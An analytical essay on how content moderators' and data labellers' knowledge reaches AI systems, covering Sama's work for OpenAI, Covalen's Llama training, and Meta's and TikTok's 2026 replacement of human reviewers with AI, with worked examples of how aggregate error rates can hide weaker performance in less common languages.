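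About three dozen workers, in three teams, labeled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The passages ranged from around 100 words to well over 1,000. Perrigo read hundreds of pages of Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, who stayed anonymous to protect their livelihoods. Sama disputed much of what he found.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
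|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its other costs. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

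The dispute about workload matters for the quality of the labels. At 250 passages a shift, a worker who took no breaks would have just over two minutes for each, which isn't enough for most people to read 1,000 words. At 70, the worker would have nearly eight minutes, enough to read most passages and write a note about anything odd. Labelers also earned commission for accuracy and speed, so they had a reason not to spend extra time on a difficult passage.

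OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had contributed to a detection tool eventually built into ChatGPT. This is one of the clearest known cases of vendor workers' judgement reaching an AI company's product. It is weaker evidence that moderators' experience did, because it's unclear whether any of the labelers had been moderators. Sama was also moderating Facebook posts from Nairobi at the time, so it employed people who knew a lot about abuse, but nothing in Perrigo's account suggests that anyone asked them to help.

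### A question with no recorded answer

In early March 2022, one of the labelers was reading a sexually explicit story that began with a rape. Later, the victim seemed to take part willingly. The labeler asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label the story as sexual violence. The document that contains her question has no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment on it.

It was a good question, because the answer depended on what the category was for. If OpenAI wanted to catch any story containing a rape, the ending made no difference. A researcher could have settled the question for the whole team in one sentence and prevented conflicting labels.

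The labeler could at least write to the people who had set the categories, which many vendor moderators can't do. But she wrote late in the project. Sama had told its workers in late February that the work was ending, and it delivered the last labels in March, so OpenAI had little reason to improve instructions for people who were about to leave. OpenAI could also have replied another way. Its researchers have described regular sessions where annotators' disagreements led to clearer instructions, but it's unclear whether Sama's workers took part.

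### How the contracts ended

In February 2022 Sama also began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama delivered 1,400 images, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that the original agreement did not mention illegal content and that OpenAI had added illegal categories in later instructions. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and had not opened the files.

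According to Sama, its East Africa team raised concerns with executives "right away", and the company ended the pilot and gave notice that it would end all its other work for OpenAI. So an objection from the vendor's staff could have a large effect within weeks. But this objection concerned illegal images, which could have put Sama itself in serious trouble. Its managers had much less reason to pursue an answer about an ambiguous label for a story, which posed no such danger.

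Workers told Perrigo that their managers had given them a different explanation. On February 14, TIME published an investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that Sama would wind down its work for OpenAI. Both the images and the bad publicity may have contributed to that decision.

In little more than a year, the vendor Sama gave up both labeling text for an AI company and moderating posts. Most of the labelers moved to lower-paid projects, and the rest lost their jobs. The decision to stop moderating content, announced in January 2023, ended some 200 jobs in Nairobi.

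Sama later lost another contract with Meta. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* reports that workers got six days' notice. That left them almost no time to pass on what they knew. Meta said Sama had not met its standards but didn't specify which ones. Sama said Meta had never told it about any shortfall. If that is true, Meta didn't give Sama the criticism it needed to improve.

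### A vendor where people did both jobs

Covalen, a vendor in Dublin, provides Meta with both content moderation and AI training. Its staff therefore had an unusually direct way to apply their knowledge of abusive content to a model. In 2025 The Journal, an Irish news site, investigated conditions for Covalen employees who moderated and trained Llama, Meta's language model. Some had to pretend to be suicidal or to be a paedophile so that Llama would learn not to comply with requests from such users. They described the work as increasingly distressing.

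A moderator who had handled real grooming reports could probably imitate an abuser more convincingly than someone who had only read a definition. It's unclear how many of these workers had that experience, or whether they could suggest changes to the rules they were training Llama to follow.

In April 2026 Covalen told staff that 720 jobs were at risk. More than 500 of these were in AI annotation, according to The Journal, and the others included moderators, quality analysts and managers. Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks large job cuts, links the losses to Meta's decision to rely less on outside moderation suppliers. Covalen had already put about 400 jobs at risk the previous November, and workers went on strike in January over redundancy pay and union recognition (RTÉ's *Fears for hundreds of jobs at outsourcing firm Covalen*).

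More than two-thirds of the threatened jobs at Covalen were in AI annotation, so moving into that work would not have protected a moderator. An AI company that outsources this work can lose its most experienced testers as quickly as a platform can lose its moderators.

### What Meta changed in 2026

When Meta announced in March that it would use fewer vendors, it said AI was better suited than people to repetitive review of graphic material and to handling abuse in which offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. Moderators' knowledge of how offenders disguise such abuse ought to be especially useful in the second kind of work, so Meta was in effect assuming that AI could now learn the disguises faster than moderators could.

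Meta had some evidence for this. In early tests, its systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much content offering or seeking sex as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In another case, the AI detected an account takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would look harmless by itself. A frontline moderator looking at one reported post would probably never see that combination, so better communication with moderators would not have produced this gain.

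Meta said people would still decide the most serious cases, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. It also said the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and could follow local slang and changing code words.

Meta trained its moderation models on earlier decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. The models could therefore pick up both the reviewers' unspoken skills and the mistakes they made in a hurry. Meta was also moving from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and aimed to have AI handle more than 90% of reviews for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

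The job cuts came soon afterwards. In April Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10% of its staff, about 8,000 people, and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled (Ruwitch 2026, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*). VCPost (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that the May 20 layoffs included people on the integrity teams, which remove harmful content and hate speech.

*Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that Meta had considered going much further. Under a plan called Project OT, executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Meta dropped a second round of layoffs, planned for November, after employees rebelled and internal data suggested that AI agents were not making staff as productive as it had hoped. Meta replied that the project was a scenario-planning exercise and that it had moved thousands of employees to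 new AI teams (Outlook Business). Project OT covered work throughout the company, so the agents' disappointing results are poor evidence about how well AI moderates posts. The investigation does show that Meta was reorganizing many other jobs at the same time.

### Teams that nobody could reach

In November 2026 the Guardian's Aisha Down reported what Meta employees thought of the results. In the wording quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026), some moderation teams had lost "half or two-thirds of their staff", but Harrison Dupré writes that some teams kept half or two-thirds. Taking the two-thirds figure, a team of 30 would have ten people left by the first account and 20 by the second.

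Employees complained that the AI struggled with nuance outside English and removed posts it should have left up, and that users now found it harder to get a mistake corrected. One employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

That employee's experience is the most specific evidence of lost knowledge in the Meta case. A guideline can outlast the team that wrote it, and a model can keep applying the team's old decisions. But if an exception starts causing mistakes, whoever decides whether to remove it needs to know why the team added it. Meta may have moved some of the team's members to other departments, where a colleague who knew their names could still ask them, but a newcomer probably wouldn't know whom to look for.

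A former Meta trainer told the Irish Examiner in September that human reviewers remained essential (Burne, 2026, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*). People who have trained reviewers know the work well, but they also have reason to value it highly. The Guardian's sources still worked at Meta and could see the new arrangements. However, they were unnamed, and employees hear about failures much more often than about posts the AI handled correctly.

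### What 13% fewer mistakes can hide

Meta told the Guardian that its new systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Improving on both measures would be a good result, because a system can easily reduce wrongful removals by removing less, or find more violations by removing more.

The employees could still be right about less common languages. In this invented example, human reviewers get 10% of their decisions wrong in every language, and 5% of decisions involve less common languages.

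| | Share of decisions | Human mistakes | AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common languages | 95% | 10% | 8% |
| Less common languages | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| All languages | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

In this hypothetical case, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, even though it makes more than twice as many in the less common languages. Meta's figures don't show that this happened. The new systems could equally have improved most in languages where Meta had few reviewers or had been giving posts to people who spoke another dialect. Meta's description of its testing doesn't include error rates by language, so outsiders can't tell which is true.

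The number of wrongful removals also depends on how many posts are checked. If people remove 1,000 posts and 100 of those removals are mistakes, AI with a 13% lower error rate would make 87 mistakes per 1,000 removals. But AI can check posts that nobody had time to review, and if it removed 2,000, it would make 174 mistakes. Users and employees would then see more wrongful removals, even though each decision was more likely to be right.

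The comparison also depends on which people Meta tested. A vendor's moderator with seconds to decide is much easier to outperform than a specialist with access to the account's history. If experienced reviewers leave and the average human error rate rises from 8% to 10%, a system whose rate stays at 8.7% would go from making more errors than people to making 13% fewer.

Meta judges the systems against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers, which could also contain mistakes. If those reviewers misunderstand a Tamil phrase, and their past decisions helped train the model, the model will probably repeat the mistake and be marked correct.

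No test will include a new code until somebody notices it, and cutting human review could delay that. If people reviewed 200 posts a day in some language, and a new code appeared in one of every hundred, they would see it about twice a day. If AI took over 90% of those reviews at random, they would see it about once every five days and might take weeks to recognize a pattern. Meta could avoid much of this delay by sending people the posts that its systems rate as most unusual, as long as the systems don't classify the code as ordinary conversation.

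### "We trained your machines"

TikTok's moderators in Berlin had complained about a similar change the year before. To work more efficiently, the company planned in 2025 to close its Berlin trust and safety department, which employed moderators for the German-speaking countries, and to cut part of the team that works with livestreamers. Eurofound (2025) puts the losses at 150 jobs in trust and safety and 15 in the livestream team, out of 400 TikTok employees in the city.

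The moderators went on strike in July. It was the first strike at a social network in Germany, according to heise online's *Berlin*. One of their slogans was "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!" (European Federation of Journalists' *Germany*). Their union, ver.di, wanted to negotiate severance pay and longer notice periods, but said TikTok refused. *Berlin's Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant* (Zimmermann and Davies, 2025) reports that many of the cases went to Berlin's labor court.

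The slogan is plausible, since platforms commonly train classifiers on moderators' decisions, but it's unclear what the training involved. The moderators may have done special exercises to train the AI, or TikTok may have used the labels from their ordinary work. Only special exercises were likely to record their reasons. Either way, the moderators were asking to be paid for training work that TikTok already had, so they had little to bargain with apart from a strike.

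The union's statement, published as The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025), says that TikTok would replace the Berlin moderators partly with AI and partly with outside providers whose working conditions are much worse. Those providers' moderators would have to learn German slang and politics partly from guidelines unless someone from the Berlin team taught them, and moderators who are losing their jobs may be reluctant to do that.

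The Berlin moderators had some advantages over Sama's labelers and Covalen's staff. TikTok employed them directly, and they worked in the region whose posts they reviewed. The evidence from FanBase, where moderators and rule writers belonged to the same department, suggests that direct employment makes it easier for a company to use what moderators know. TikTok still did not keep the Berlin moderators. It may have decided that its models already contained enough of their knowledge, or that the rest was too expensive to keep.

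### Too many changes at once

Even good data on TikTok's mistakes before and after the cuts might not reveal the effect of losing the Berlin team. If German moderation got worse, the cause could be the AI, the outside providers or the loss of people who knew the local slang.

Meta's case is even harder to interpret because the company made several changes within about a year and a half. It focused enforcement on the most severe violations, introduced language models, switched to a different model, reduced its use of vendors and laid off staff. Any of these changes could have caused the wrongful removal of an Arabic post, or the old reviewers might have made the same mistake. The insiders' complaints are consistent with Meta having lost knowledge it needed, but also with a new, badly adjusted system and too few people left to handle appeals.

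Meta is introducing the systems in phases, which could help to separate the causes. It could have AI take over reviews in two similar languages but keep the experienced reviewers in only one, to advise on the policy and correct the AI. If mistakes rose only in the other language, losing the reviewers would be the most likely explanation, whereas if they rose equally in both, the AI would probably be the cause. People who speak each language and did not help to train the model would need to provide the correct answers for the comparison.

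In October 2026, the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, opened an inquiry into the use of language models in moderation. Meta has promised to seek the board's views as it shifts review work to AI. The board could ask for error rates by language, when AI took over each kind of review, and how many experienced reviewers remained afterwards. It could also interview people from the disbanded teams while they still remember why they wrote their exceptions.
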